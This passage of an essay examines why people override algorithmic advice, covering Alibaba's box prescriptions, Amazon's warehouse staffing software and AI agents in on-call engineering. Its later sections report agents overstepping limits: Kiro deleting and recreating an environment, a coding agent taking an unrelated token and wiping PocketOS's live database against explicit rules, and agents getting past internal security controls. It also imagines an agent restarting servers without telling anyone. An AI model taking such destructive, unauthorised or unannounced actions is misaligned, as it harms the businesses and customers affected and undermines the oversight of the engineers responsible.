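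But a larger box can also be the better-informed choice. In *HERB* (2025), a study of automated packing, one method that placed large items first put things like an egg carton and a bleach bottle at the bottom, where they made an unstable base for everything else. A packer who noticed such a problem and chose a larger box would appear to have made a complexity deviation, even though the reason was better information.

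The "complexity" label also combines different causes, because Sun and colleagues use it for packers who dislike the instructions, cannot follow them or simply exercise their discretion. It is plausible that some packers cannot follow them, since tight packing is hard even for professionals. *Learning Practically Feasible Policies for Online 3D Bin Packing* (2021) describes a packing game in which a program filled 70.4% of the available space on average. Fifteen people who load pallets for a living filled 57.6%, only slightly more than the 55.2% filled by computer science students. But the players had to find their own arrangements, whereas Alibaba's packers had instructions to follow.

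### Prescribing a larger box in advance

Sun and colleagues designed a new algorithm that uses machine learning to predict when packers are likely to move an order to a larger box, then adjusts the prescription for those "targeted packages" before the packer sees it. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, it targets packages whose predicted chance of an override is above 50%.

Some invented times show how this could help. Suppose an order takes 60 seconds to pack in the small box, 65 seconds in a larger one, and 90 seconds if the packer starts with the small box and then switches. If the chance of a switch is *p*, prescribing the small box takes an average of

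60(1 − *p*) + 90*p* = 60 + 30*p* seconds.

The larger box is faster on average when *p* is above one in six, even though the smaller box would be faster if packers always followed the instructions.

The researchers tested the new algorithm in a randomised field experiment. It covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages between 27 August and 9 September 2018, according to Van Mieghem and colleagues' summary of the paper, published by Northwestern University's Kellogg School. The researchers randomly assigned each order to the new algorithm or to Alibaba's original one, so the same packer could receive prescriptions from both. Differences between fast and slow packers are therefore unlikely to explain the results. But the experiment could not show whether packers would trust the new algorithm more over time, because they had no period of using only that algorithm.

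Packers switched to a larger box than prescribed for 29.5% of targeted packages with the original algorithm and 23.8% with the new one, a relative fall of about 19%. Average packing time for the targeted packages fell by 4.5%.

The Kellogg summary instead gives a fall in "deviation probability" from 30.1% to 24.5%. This could be a broader measure that includes other departures, or the figures could come from an earlier draft. The paper's figures are better to use, and they already appeared in Sun and colleagues' 2020 working paper.

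Switching fell partly because of how the researchers counted it. If the software prescribes the larger box that a packer would have chosen, using that box no longer counts as a switch. Packing time is a better test because it does not depend on this definition. Packers still moved nearly a quarter of the targeted packages to a larger box than the one prescribed, so most of the switching remained under the new algorithm.

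The fall in switching probably explains only about half of the 4.5% reduction in packing time. If a switch makes packing take 50% longer, reducing the switching rate from 29.5% to 23.8% would cut average packing time by about 2.5%. The rest may have come from packers who would have managed with the smaller box but worked faster with more room.

The effect on the warehouse as a whole was also much smaller than 4.5%. If packers switch to a larger box for about 4.35% of all packages and 29.5% of targeted ones, targeted packages can make up at most about 15% of the total. The saving across all packages was therefore probably around 1% or less, though that can still be worth a lot of money at Alibaba's scale. Olin Business School reports that the algorithm could save more than $2.6 million a year, while Washington University in St. Louis' *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing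 time* (2020) puts the figure at more than $3 million.

### Surprise or difficulty

The published results do not compare the prescribed box with the one each packer expected, so they provide no direct evidence about surprise. Surprise and difficulty probably often occur together. For example, four cartons that barely fit in a box will look too big for it, so the prescription is both unexpected and hard to carry out. To separate the two, researchers could ask packers to choose a box before seeing the prescription. They could then compare equally difficult packages where the prescription did and did not match the packer's choice.

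The four explanations that the early research suggested also leave out the difficulty of carrying out an action. One of them concerned the effort of checking whether an action is right, but a packer may be sure that the prescribed box is right and still fail to fill it as instructed. Similarly, some players in the kitchen game meant to follow the tip and failed, and Google's operators complained about having to enter recommendations by hand. Difficulty can explain rejections only when people have to carry out the action themselves. Software that stops a pump on its own does not need the operator's help, so the Alibaba results are a poor guide to why operators override such systems.

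Whether a prescription is good also depends on how hard it is for packers to follow. The smallest box that could hold an order may serve the warehouse's goals worse than a larger one if packers often abandon it halfway through. Some complexity deviations are therefore not rejections of good advice.

In information deviations, packers rejected a prescription and found a better solution, which is evidence against the strong claim that quality makes no difference. Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) found something similar among call workers whose tool displayed risk scores. A glitch made some scores wrong, and the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation in those cases.

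Overrides can help in some cases and still reduce profits on average. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations and profitability fell by 5.8% as a result. But overrides raised profits for products in their growth stage, possibly because the tool had little past data on them and the merchants had better information.

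### What the larger boxes cost

The air traffic researchers matched advice to an individual's style, whereas the Alibaba researchers changed the prescription for packages that packers in general were likely to move. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet turn the second idea into a general method. They use π to stand for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. If a person follows the software's policy a fraction θ of the time and otherwise does what they usually do, the result is

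π(actual) = θ × π(software) + (1 − θ) × π(usual).

The method searches for the software policy that makes the *actual* policy perform best. That software policy may give advice that would not be the best if people always followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that when a plan assumes perfect obedience, even rare departures from it can produce far worse results than either following it fully or keeping to the person's usual practice. This can happen when a plan's early steps help only if the later ones follow. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) extends the method to cases where θ is unknown, by learning from experience how often the person follows the advice.

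Grand-Clément and Pauphilet stress that they aim to improve performance, not obedience. People would perfectly obey software that recommended whatever they already do, but it would be useless. Similarly, the switching rate alone would be a poor measure of the Alibaba algorithm, since prescribing the largest box for every order would end almost all switching to larger boxes.

The new algorithm probably prescribed many unnecessarily large boxes, because with the original algorithm packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. Unnecessarily large boxes use more cardboard and take up more space in a van. Olin Business School acknowledges that the cost of box material may rise but expects the time saved to be worth more. The Washington University article describes the research as reducing material costs. That is possible if packers who give up on a prescribed box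 tend to take one that is far too big, but prescribing larger boxes makes an increase more likely. Packers and the warehouse benefit from faster packing, while customers have more packaging to throw away and the environment suffers. Cainiao had developed its software partly to reduce packaging waste.

A company could show packers a picture of the pinwheel arrangement instead of giving way to them or enforcing the original prescription. The picture might let them use the small box without much delay. For the jumper, the company could correct the software. *Box Suite Recommendation* (2020) describes a packing algorithm that treats foldable items as liquid that can fill any empty space. It checks that the box has enough total volume and that each rigid carton fits. With that rule, the software would have prescribed the small box. The new Alibaba algorithm was designed around switches to larger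 boxes, so it made no use of what packers knew about smaller ones.

Imdahl describes a model, developed with Schmidt and Hoberg, that predicts whether a human planner's override would improve on the system's recommendation. This is more useful than predicting only whether the planner will override it. The system sends an order to a planner only if the chance of an improvement justifies the planner's time, and it automates the rest, which came to more than 70% of orders. Planners changed 5.9% of the orders they still reviewed, and even after this selection, only 47% of those changes were improvements.

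That method needs a record of how both choices turn out, which overrides tend to prevent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which even a perfectly rational person may overrule a machine forever, because they see results only when they choose to act. Prescribing the larger box in advance also leaves the company with no record of whether the smaller one would have worked. If packers became more skilled, the algorithm could keep prescribing larger boxes they no longer needed. Cainiao could guard against this by still prescribing the original box for a small random share of targeted packages, as the researchers did for their control group.

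## Staffing software in Amazon's warehouses

In some Amazon warehouses, software recommends which part of the building people should work in, and managers accept or override its advice. Alibaba's packers, by contrast, could change only how they packed the order in front of them. Business Insider described Amazon's software in June 2026 and reported in July, based on internal documents and Slack messages, that some managers kept bypassing it.

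### Reassigning workers every three minutes

Amazon calls the software Full Facility Load Balancing. It forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes and recommends moving workers between roles, according to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises the June article. For example, if packers are falling behind while the people who unload trucks wait for the next truck, it might recommend sending some unloaders to pack. Over a ten-hour shift, it would recalculate staffing needs about 200 times.

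Amazon's planners estimated that the software could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 an hour, so they seem to have assumed that Amazon would stop paying for every hour saved. The saving would be smaller if managers ignored some of the recommended moves or workers lost much time walking between stations. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not real productivity. The estimates can't establish whether the software gives good advice, even if they are accurate.

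### What the managers did and why

IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese technology site's detailed account of the July article, reports that some managers ignored the recommendations. Others asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls, or wanted warehouse heads to be able to do so. Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some sites assigned too many people, edited time records by hand to hide hours, and used loopholes in the rules. Soon after Amazon first tested a version that enforced the recommendations, one manager asked for it to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended enforcement within minutes.

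The managers mainly complained that the software lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. They said it recommended cutting staff during brief dips in package volume and took people away from urgent work. One asked in Slack whether the software understood that a worker who was six foot three and 250 pounds was far better at a certain task than a 67-year-old colleague who was under five feet tall and under 100 pounds.

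Other complaints were about faults. Workers temporarily couldn't receive new tasks while systems synchronised, and one manager blamed the automatic staffing changes for packages that kept circulating through the warehouse instead of getting through on the first pass. If that manager was right, the request to switch the system off was a response to a wrong action, whether or not the action was also unexpected.

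Reacting to a brief lull can be wasteful even when the software measures the lull correctly. Suppose a worker has half the usual amount of work during a lull, and would be fully busy at another station six minutes' walk away. If the lull lasts *D* minutes and the worker stays put, they do 0.5*D* minutes of useful work. If they go and come back, they do *D* − 12, because they lose six minutes each way. Moving is better only when

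*D* − 12 > 0.5*D*, which means *D* > 24 minutes.

A manager who knows a truck will arrive in ten minutes is therefore right to keep the worker, just as some Alibaba packers were right to choose a smaller box. But the manager may not know about a backlog that the software has counted at the other end of the building.

Amazon said publicly that the premise of the July story was wrong. According to a spokesperson, the company was testing the technology in a small number of US warehouses, and managers still made the final staffing decisions, with better information from the software. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) had described another Amazon AI system in similar terms. The spokesperson added that some of the reported views came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations from the pilot. The spokesperson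 also said that only a few managers used the Slack channel, which was meant to collect constructive feedback.

The point about the channel is fair, since people mostly use that kind of channel to report problems. The published accounts are useful evidence of why managers objected, but not of how often, because they don't give the share of recommendations that managers overrode. They also don't compare the results with what would have happened otherwise.

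### Enforcement and the AutoFlow trial

Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough on their own, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. They planned to track overrides more closely, limit how far managers could depart from the recommendations, and count a drop in manual interventions as a success. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes an Amazon planning document as saying, "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

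The number of interventions, like the switching rate at Alibaba, is a poor measure of success because Amazon could bring it close to zero by forbidding overrides.

Amazon had tried a milder form of enforcement before. Its managers once used spreadsheets and intuition to decide how many people each station needed. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that, from about 2014, the company flew its spreadsheet experts to Seattle, where engineers turned their methods into a program called AutoFlow. Early versions recommended putting half an employee at one station and half at another.

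In the spring of 2019, executives told the managers of BFI4, a large warehouse outside Seattle, to rely on AutoFlow, staffing software that updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could override it if they saw a problem, but executives mostly expected them to leave it alone. "The message early on was to let the train run into the wall," said Evan Shobe, who ran the shipping department at the time. Shobe thought the team would do better than the software and found the instruction "a really hard pill to swallow."

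At first Shobe seems to have been right. AutoFlow overreacted to modest shifts in demand, sending workers to new stations and back a couple of hours later. But it improved over time, and in 2021 Shobe, by then the warehouse's general manager, said the staff relied on software to help them make the right decisions.

Overriding AutoFlow in its early months would probably have saved the warehouse some time, but it would also have hidden some of the software's mistakes. Because executives had said in advance that they would tolerate failures, managers presumably had less reason to fear being blamed for them. Compulsory use is also one way out of the air traffic researchers' paradox that people need to use a system before they trust it but won't use it until they do.

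However, the trial is weak evidence that enforcement works. Bloomberg Businessweek gave no figures for the warehouse's performance before and after, and the engineers might have fixed the same faults if managers had overridden the software and explained why. Managers complained of overreaction again in 2026, about software that recalculates five times as often.

### Measuring advice that people don't follow

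Amazon's planners also argued for enforcement on the grounds that they could not really measure the algorithm's accuracy without it. This is only partly true. If the software predicts that trucks will bring 4,000 packages in the next hour, someone can count the packages whether or not managers follow the advice. But if a manager refuses to make a recommended move, nobody can observe how the warehouse would have run with it.

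Looking only at the moves that managers accept doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 moves, of which 700 would help and 300 would do harm. Managers with good judgment might accept 600 of the good moves and 100 of the bad ones. About 86% of the accepted moves would then be good, compared with 70% of all the recommendations, so the software would look better than it is. But if managers accept only the moves they would have made anyway, the software appears to add nothing, because the moves that could have improved on their judgment never happen.

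The recommendations also depend on one another. The software might recommend moving three people from unloading to packing because it is also recommending that two others replace them. If the manager of those two keeps them, unloading will be short of staff, even though the first manager followed the recommendation. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters* describes a programme in which this dependence mattered less, because employees were deciding how much stock to order.

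In that programme, called Hands off the Wheel, Amazon shifted work such as forecasting demand, ordering stock and negotiating prices to algorithms, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) also reported. Its scientists tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's staff had achieved, so they could learn something about the formula's quality before anyone had to follow it. Executives later set targets for the share of decisions that employees should leave untouched, and in some cases required a senior manager's approval for an override.

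Simulation works fairly well for stock decisions because past sales show roughly what customers wanted. It is harder for staffing because moving workers changes where packages pile up, and old records can't show the backlog that a different arrangement would have produced. A simulation could still catch some bad advice, such as sending a worker on a 12-minute round trip during a 15-minute lull.

Hidden hours make the records unreliable. If eight people did work recorded as the work of six, software that learns from those records may recommend too few people next time. The manager would then have a better reason to override the software and another reason to hide hours. Stricter enforcement could make this worse by leaving managers no other way to keep enough staff.

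Requiring managers to follow every recommendation also keeps engineers from seeing what the managers would have done instead. The engineers may never learn that a truck was ten minutes away or that the replacement worker couldn't lift the packages. And they won't know whether the software did better unless they compare its results with those of managers who are free to make their own decisions.

### What a fair test would need

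A fair test would randomly choose, for each day in a warehouse, whether managers decide the staffing without the software's recommendations, see the recommendations and can override them, or must follow them except in an emergency. The Trane cooling trials also alternated between two controllers by day. If the days when managers had to follow the recommendations went better than the days without them, the software would be a better guide than the managers on average. If the days with optional recommendations went best, it would be worth letting managers override the software.

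The test would have to measure the whole building, because one area can improve by taking workers from another. It should count all hours actually worked, late packages, packages that had to go round again, and injuries. Backlogs can carry over from one day to the next, so the researchers might need to assign whole weeks instead of days. If a manager had the software switched off partway through an enforced day, that day should still count as enforced, because excluding such days would remove the software's worst days from the results.

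This would measure the software's overall effect, but not whether a particular kind of override was sensible. To test that, managers could record what they would have done whenever they disagreed with the software. Where both options were safe, researchers could choose at random between the manager's and the software's, then compare the results in all the areas affected. They would need many such cases, because moving one or two workers has little effect compared with a warehouse's ordinary variation. None of the published accounts describes such a test at Amazon.

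### Surprise, targets and authority

Managers may also refuse sound advice for reasons unrelated to surprise. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* reports that managers distrusted the recommendations particularly when they seemed to leave their own area too short-staffed to stay productive. For example, if moving two workers cut one area's output by 60 packages an hour and raised another's by 100, the building would gain 40, but the first manager's results would get worse. That manager might expect the recommendation, agree that it was best for the building, and still refuse it.

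Output targets also affect the people the software moves. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, describes how they react to managers' interventions and to the productivity rates they must meet. A worker sent to an unfamiliar station may find it harder to keep up the required rate, which gives a manager another reason to object to the move.

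Looking at which recommendations managers refuse could help to distinguish these motives. Managers who distrust surprising advice should resist unexpected offers of extra workers as well as unexpected requests to give workers up, while managers who are protecting their targets should resist only the requests. Assigning too many people and hiding hours both leave an area with more staff than the software recommends, which fits protecting targets better. But both also fit an honest belief that having too few workers does more harm than too many, for instance because a missed truck costs more than an idle hour.

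Amazon could test whether managers' targets lead them to override the software by judging some managers on the whole building's results for a few months. If those managers then overrode it much less, their targets were probably a large part of the reason. If they overrode it as often as before, missing information or distrust would be more likely explanations.

Changing the targets would still leave open who has authority over staffing. In Shopifreaks, Paul Drecksler writes that it is hard to get managers to trust software with decisions the company still holds them accountable for, and suggests that they also see the software as a threat to their jobs. Some Amazon employees had that worry about the Hands off the Wheel programme. At a meeting about its goals, one asked whether they were working themselves out of a job, and the presenter eventually acknowledged that the programme would reduce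 human involvement.

Amazon uses the same phrase for labour planning. Kamnani, in *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, describes a platform that plans staffing for more than 100 North American sorting centres and is moving them towards "fully autonomous, 'hands-off-the-wheel' planning". The published accounts don't show that any warehouse manager overrode the software to protect a job. Still, managers who fear for their jobs have little reason to welcome more accurate software. If Amazon stopped managers from overriding it, they would all be answerable for staffing they could no longer change, unless Amazon also changed what it holds them responsible for.

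## AI agents in on-call software teams

Online services can fail at any hour, so engineers on software teams take turns being on call. When monitoring software detects a problem, such as a rise in failed payments, it sends an alert, called a page, to the on-call engineer's phone. The engineer diagnoses the fault, acts on it and is responsible for the result. In the 2026 conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie describes being paged at 3 a.m. and again at 4:30, then having to look presentable at a 9 a.m. meeting.

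Some teams now give part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run queries and commands on their own. Depending on its permissions, an agent may stop at a diagnosis, write a fix for someone to approve, or change the live system itself. On-call engineers, like Amazon's warehouse managers, remain responsible for a system that software may also be changing.

### What changed?

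Outages often follow a change, so responders soon ask what changed just beforehand. The change might be new code, a new setting or a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off). Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, says services there change so often that staff built a tracker of the major changes. If a recent change looks suspicious and is easy to undo, the quickest test is to undo it and see whether the errors stop.

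Automation makes some of these changes. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes an October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Two copies of the same program were updating the records computers use to find a service. One copy stalled and then applied an outdated plan, and the other deleted the record that had just gone live. An important database service was down for nearly three hours.

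An agent that changes the live system adds another possible cause for responders to rule out. If they don't know about the change, they may mistake its effects for part of the fault.

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its payment service at 2:00 a.m. The new version keeps opening database connections without closing them. By 2:40 it has used every available connection, and payments start to fail. An alarm wakes the on-call engineer at 2:41. At 2:43 an agent restarts the payment servers, which clears the connections, and payments work again.

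The restart is correct, because it lets customers pay for the next 40 minutes, but the agent does not announce it. The engineer logs in at 2:46 and finds no errors and a set of servers that started three minutes ago. This looks like a crash followed by a recovery, so the engineer spends 20 minutes looking for the cause of a crash that never happened. The engineer does not suspect the 2:00 release, since it ran for 40 minutes without trouble and is running well now. A graph of the past hour would show the number of connections climbing steadily from 2:00, but the engineer has no reason to open it. At 3:06 the engineer goes back to bed, and at 3:23 payments fail again.

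A short message would probably have prevented this: "Restarted the payment servers at 2:43. All database connections were in use, rising since the 2:00 release." The engineer could then have returned to the old version before three o'clock. Without the agent, the engineer would have found the service still failing with all its connections in use and might also have found the bug sooner, but customers could not have paid in the meantime. If the engineer switches off automatic restarts after such a night, it will look in the record like the rejection of a correct action, but the engineer's actual complaint is that nobody knew about the restart.

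### The Kiro team's agent

The team that runs the service behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, uses an agent built on Kiro to investigate the service's alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) explains how this works. Somarouthu is a developer on the team, and the post appeared on Kiro's website, so it also promotes the product.

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from one of the AI models Kiro offers were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It confirmed that customers were affected, listed the explanations it had ruled out, narrowed the cause to a bug or a problem with scaling capacity, and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and replied with one sentence choosing what to do.

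A program monitors the queue of alarms and starts a separate agent session for each one. The agent reads an index of 107 playbooks, each written for a particular situation, and opens the one that matches. When a judgment is unclear, the system queries models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree.

Somarouthu says the team trusts the agent partly because its work is easy to check. Every claim it posts links to the query that produced it, so an engineer can look at the data directly. Engineers review the playbooks like code, including those the agent drafts after a new kind of incident. Over thousands of completed runs, they have also made hundreds of corrections, which the system supplies to later sessions.

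The agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, so it can't use them to restart servers or delete data. The engineer decides what to do about the fault. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest.

The 96.9% is the share of calls that only read data, and it doesn't measure how much damage the other calls could do. In an investigation with 300 calls, about nine would do something other than read, and a single one could delete a database if the agent had permission. The read-only access is therefore a better reason for trust than the 96.9%, because a wrong query wastes some time but doesn't change the service.

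The agent has also made a surprising finding that proved useful. A week before the Sunday alarm, errors from another new model looked like a general shortage of capacity. The agent matched each error to a record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated sections. An engineer who doubted the finding could have started by checking that figure. Further checks exposed a hidden bug in software the service depends on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done this work, but not in the middle of an incident on a weekend night.

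Amazon had a worse experience with Kiro when the tool had more access. The Financial Times reported, in a story carried by The Standard, that Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. Engineers had let the tool make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment." Amazon said the cause was misconfigured access controls, not AI, and that the disruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs in one of its 39 regions.

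These explanations are compatible, since a person can give a tool too much access by mistake and the tool can then use it in a way nobody expected. In response, Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems.

### A correct surprise and a plausible mistake

Palcuie's job is to keep Anthropic's AI model Claude available, and since about January 2026 he has often consulted Claude before looking at his own monitoring screens. One incident on New Year's Eve particularly impressed him. Claude traced rising server errors to a bug that appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images. It then found that these requests came from about 200 accounts, which had all started that night. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of which had not yet sent anything. Claude concluded that this was fraud.

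Palcuie was shocked, and says he would have reported a software bug without alerting the team that handles account abuse. As an expert, he accepted the unexpected conclusion because he could see the evidence. Acting on it also carried little risk, since a false alarm would have taken up only part of that team's evening.

Palcuie's main example of failure is a conclusion that looks obvious but is wrong. A language model keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed in a KV cache, which saves it from repeating calculations. If Claude's servers lose this cache, they have to process a lot of text again. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double just as the errors appear. When he asks Claude about such a graph, it answers that demand has risen and he should add servers. But the lost cache caused the extra requests, so it is better to find out why the cache failed.

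Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times for confusing correlation with cause. He can write the lesson into its instructions, but he expects it to make the same mistake in situations they don't cover. He also thinks a new colleague would immediately believe the capacity explanation. The pilots who accepted Hanover as their alternative airport made a similar mistake, because the advice matched what they would have thought of anyway. An engineer who examines only surprising conclusions would check the fraud finding but accept the wrong capacity diagnosis.

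This is also a reason to be cautious about the Kiro team's Sunday diagnosis, which left the engineer to choose between a bug and a capacity problem. Claude had trouble telling those two kinds of explanation apart at Anthropic, although the services and faults were different.

Palcuie told the audience that Claude could not take over on-call work, but expected models to improve. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, a later account from another team at the company, describes Claude as the first responder when the systems that build and test software fail. In one case, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and Claude found that they disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. This is progress, but on lower-stakes work, because a missing test does not immediately interrupt customers.

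### Agents as first responders

In *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), software engineer Boris Tane argues that agents should answer alarms first. He is building a company on this idea. He says teams set their alarms to ignore small changes because waking an engineer is expensive. An agent costs much less, so it could investigate thousands of small signs of trouble, such as a 3% slowdown in the slowest requests, before they become outages. Agents also write much of the code now, and Tane thinks teams can't keep releasing it faster if people must investigate every failure.

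In Tane's plan, the agent closes false alarms with an explanation, fixes what it can and wakes an engineer only for a problem it cannot solve. He wants the investigation to end with a pull request (a proposed code change that a person can accept or reject) rather than just a summary. He says trust is the main obstacle, and adds that engineers have built their identities around the current way of working.

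Tane suggests a low-effort trial. A team picks its noisiest alarm, gives an agent read access and has it post its findings before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often an engineer concluded something that the agent had not.

Testing an agent on a team's noisiest alarm and having engineers judge its answers makes the test too easy to pass. Engineers should write down their own diagnosis before reading the agent's, because they may otherwise simply agree with it. The noisiest alarm is also likely to be false most of the time. If 98 of 100 alerts are false, an agent that always reports no fault will be right 98 times and miss both real faults. A better trial would include known past outages and count the agent's wrong conclusions as well as its omissions.

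Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to fix many problems, but worries about an incident in which an agent repeatedly tries to fix something it can't, making the outage worse each time. People who join in later then have to separate the original fault from the effects of the failed repairs, perhaps while the agent is still attempting more.

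Hochstein adds that agents can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would. He cites a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security controls. People can usually predict how a colleague will approach a problem, which helps them reconstruct what the colleague did. Hochstein thinks more capable models may be harder to predict.

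The two disagree mainly about whether an agent will recognise when it can't solve a problem. Tane's plan depends on the agent calling for help when that happens. Palcuie's experience suggests that it won't always do so, since Claude repeatedly gave the same confident wrong answer. Hochstein's scenario, however, is a prediction, and requires an agent with permission to change the live system unsupervised. If the agent can only propose code changes, failed repairs can't accumulate before anyone sees them. Tane's essay allows for both arrangements.

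In *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), a November episode of the DevOps Paradox podcast, Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the software company OneUptime, says he would put an AI agent on call now but would not have done so six months earlier. His agent would investigate and write a fix, then wake someone to approve it. The host, Darin Pope, does not think he could do the same.

Even if an AI agent succeeds as first responder, it could leave engineers less able to handle the incidents left to them. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, applies Bainbridge's warning to on-call work and argues that engineers learn how their systems behave by fixing routine faults. Palcuie has the same concern about an engineer who approves Claude's suggestion of a rollback (a return to the previous version), because the engineer may learn little from it even though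 it works.

Google's *AI in SRE* argues the opposite, that artificially preserving manual skills is counterproductive and engineers should instead design the limits agents work within. That may be efficient, but engineers still have to learn what those limits should be. The managers in the Trane cooling trials knew their plants well and still struggled to list every unacceptable situation in advance.

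### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, bases this account on an interview and a public post by the founder, Jeremy Crane. The agent was doing a routine task, not responding to an outage, but an on-call agent with similar access could make the same mistake.

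Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it found mismatched login credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an access token to do this, a piece of text that works like a password, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. The token allowed almost any action in the account, including deleting volumes.

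The volume had the same name in the test environment and the live service. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the command deleted the live database and its backup in nine seconds. Crane realised something was wrong when messages arrived about systems going down. Rental businesses lost reservation records and new customer sign-ups, and Crane was still working to restore service 30 hours later.

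An engineer who saw the proposed deletion would have been right to stop it without working out the agent's reasoning or being sure that the action was wrong. Deleting storage is an odd way to fix a credential mismatch, and taking a token from an unrelated file is another warning sign. A small company lost its records because the deletion went ahead, whereas stopping a harmless deletion would have meant a delay of a few minutes.

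Crane had no chance to become suspicious, because the deletion ran without waiting for a person to review it. Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's settings, but the agent acted despite them. Instructions in a prompt only work if the model follows them, while a token without permission to delete volumes would have blocked the command regardless.

### What engineers trust, and what they check

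Several field studies from 2026 looked at how on-call engineers respond to AI diagnoses. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an assistant that investigates faults in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The assistant can read data from the system but not change it, and it posts its diagnosis below the original alert in the chat program Slack. The researchers deliberately caused ten kinds of fault, and the assistant named the right cause every time.

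The researchers also interviewed six on-call engineers at a partner company, who trusted the diagnoses but doubted the recommended fixes. Their doubts seem justified, because the diagnoses were also better than the fixes when the researchers tested the AI system and scored its summaries. These engineers responded to quality, contrary to the strong claim that it makes no difference. A diagnosis is also easier to check, since the evidence is already in the records, whereas a fix depends on what the software will do next. The study is small, with six engineers and ten staged faults, and the researchers call it preliminary.

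At the Chinese technology company Huawei, half an hour of an incident can produce more than two million lines of logs, the records programs keep of what they do. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces these to a ranked list of possible causes. In 110 runs on 11 past incidents, the system put the true cause among its first three suggestions more than 90% of the time and took 27 seconds on average.

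Before the language model writes anything, ordinary statistics pick out suspicious values. The system flags a value *v*, such as a particular server address, when

*P*(*v* | error) > 0.01 and *P*(*v* | error) / *P*(*v* | success) > 3.

The value must therefore appear in more than 1% of the error records and be over three times as common there as in the successful ones. In one incident, one app version appeared in 26.5% of the errors and none of the successes. The report includes these figures and the matching log entries. Engineers named this section, which let them check a claim without reading through the logs themselves, as a key reason for adopting the system.

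Such figures make a correlation easy to confirm, but they do not establish the cause. An app version could be common among the errors because most of its users are in a region where a server has failed. An engineer who confirms the 26.5% and checks nothing else could make the same mistake that Palcuie kept correcting in Claude.

Long explanations also take time to check. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), incident specialist Beth Adele Long says that judging an AI's "wall of text" takes much more effort than judging a colleague's brief remark. Responders know which colleagues speak up only when they are sure. John Allspaw, another specialist, warns in the same discussion that people misjudge how much time AI saves. He cites a 2025 experiment by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made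 them 19% slower. The experiment covered coding with much older tools, so it is poor evidence of how fast agents are now, but it is still a good reason to time on-call work instead of asking engineers whether it feels faster.

Surveys offer larger samples but less information about on-call decisions. According to paddo, the monitoring company New Relic surveyed 200 engineering leaders in June 2026. Of these, 94% rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more incidents that they could trace to AI-written code. As paddo points out, the leaders' answers don't link particular reviews to later failures. Aquino cites a 2026 report from IBM's research institute in which 55% of organisations were developing or deploying a way of working based on AI agents. That figure combines plans with actual use and doesn't show how many organisations give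 agents access to a live system.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of research on agents in operations, found no study focused mainly on how people work with such an agent over a long period. So nobody can say with much confidence whether engineers check the agent's actions more or less carefully after a year of working with it, or how many good actions they reject.

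### Permissions, announcements and undo

Long recommends read-only access during incidents because any permission powerful enough to be useful is probably dangerous too, and responders have enough to do without reversing a "bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed." The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) also recommends starting with an agent that only investigates and reports. It warns that restarting the wrong thing can turn a partial outage into a full one, and recommends limiting how much any single command can affect, much as plant operators set limits for cooling software.

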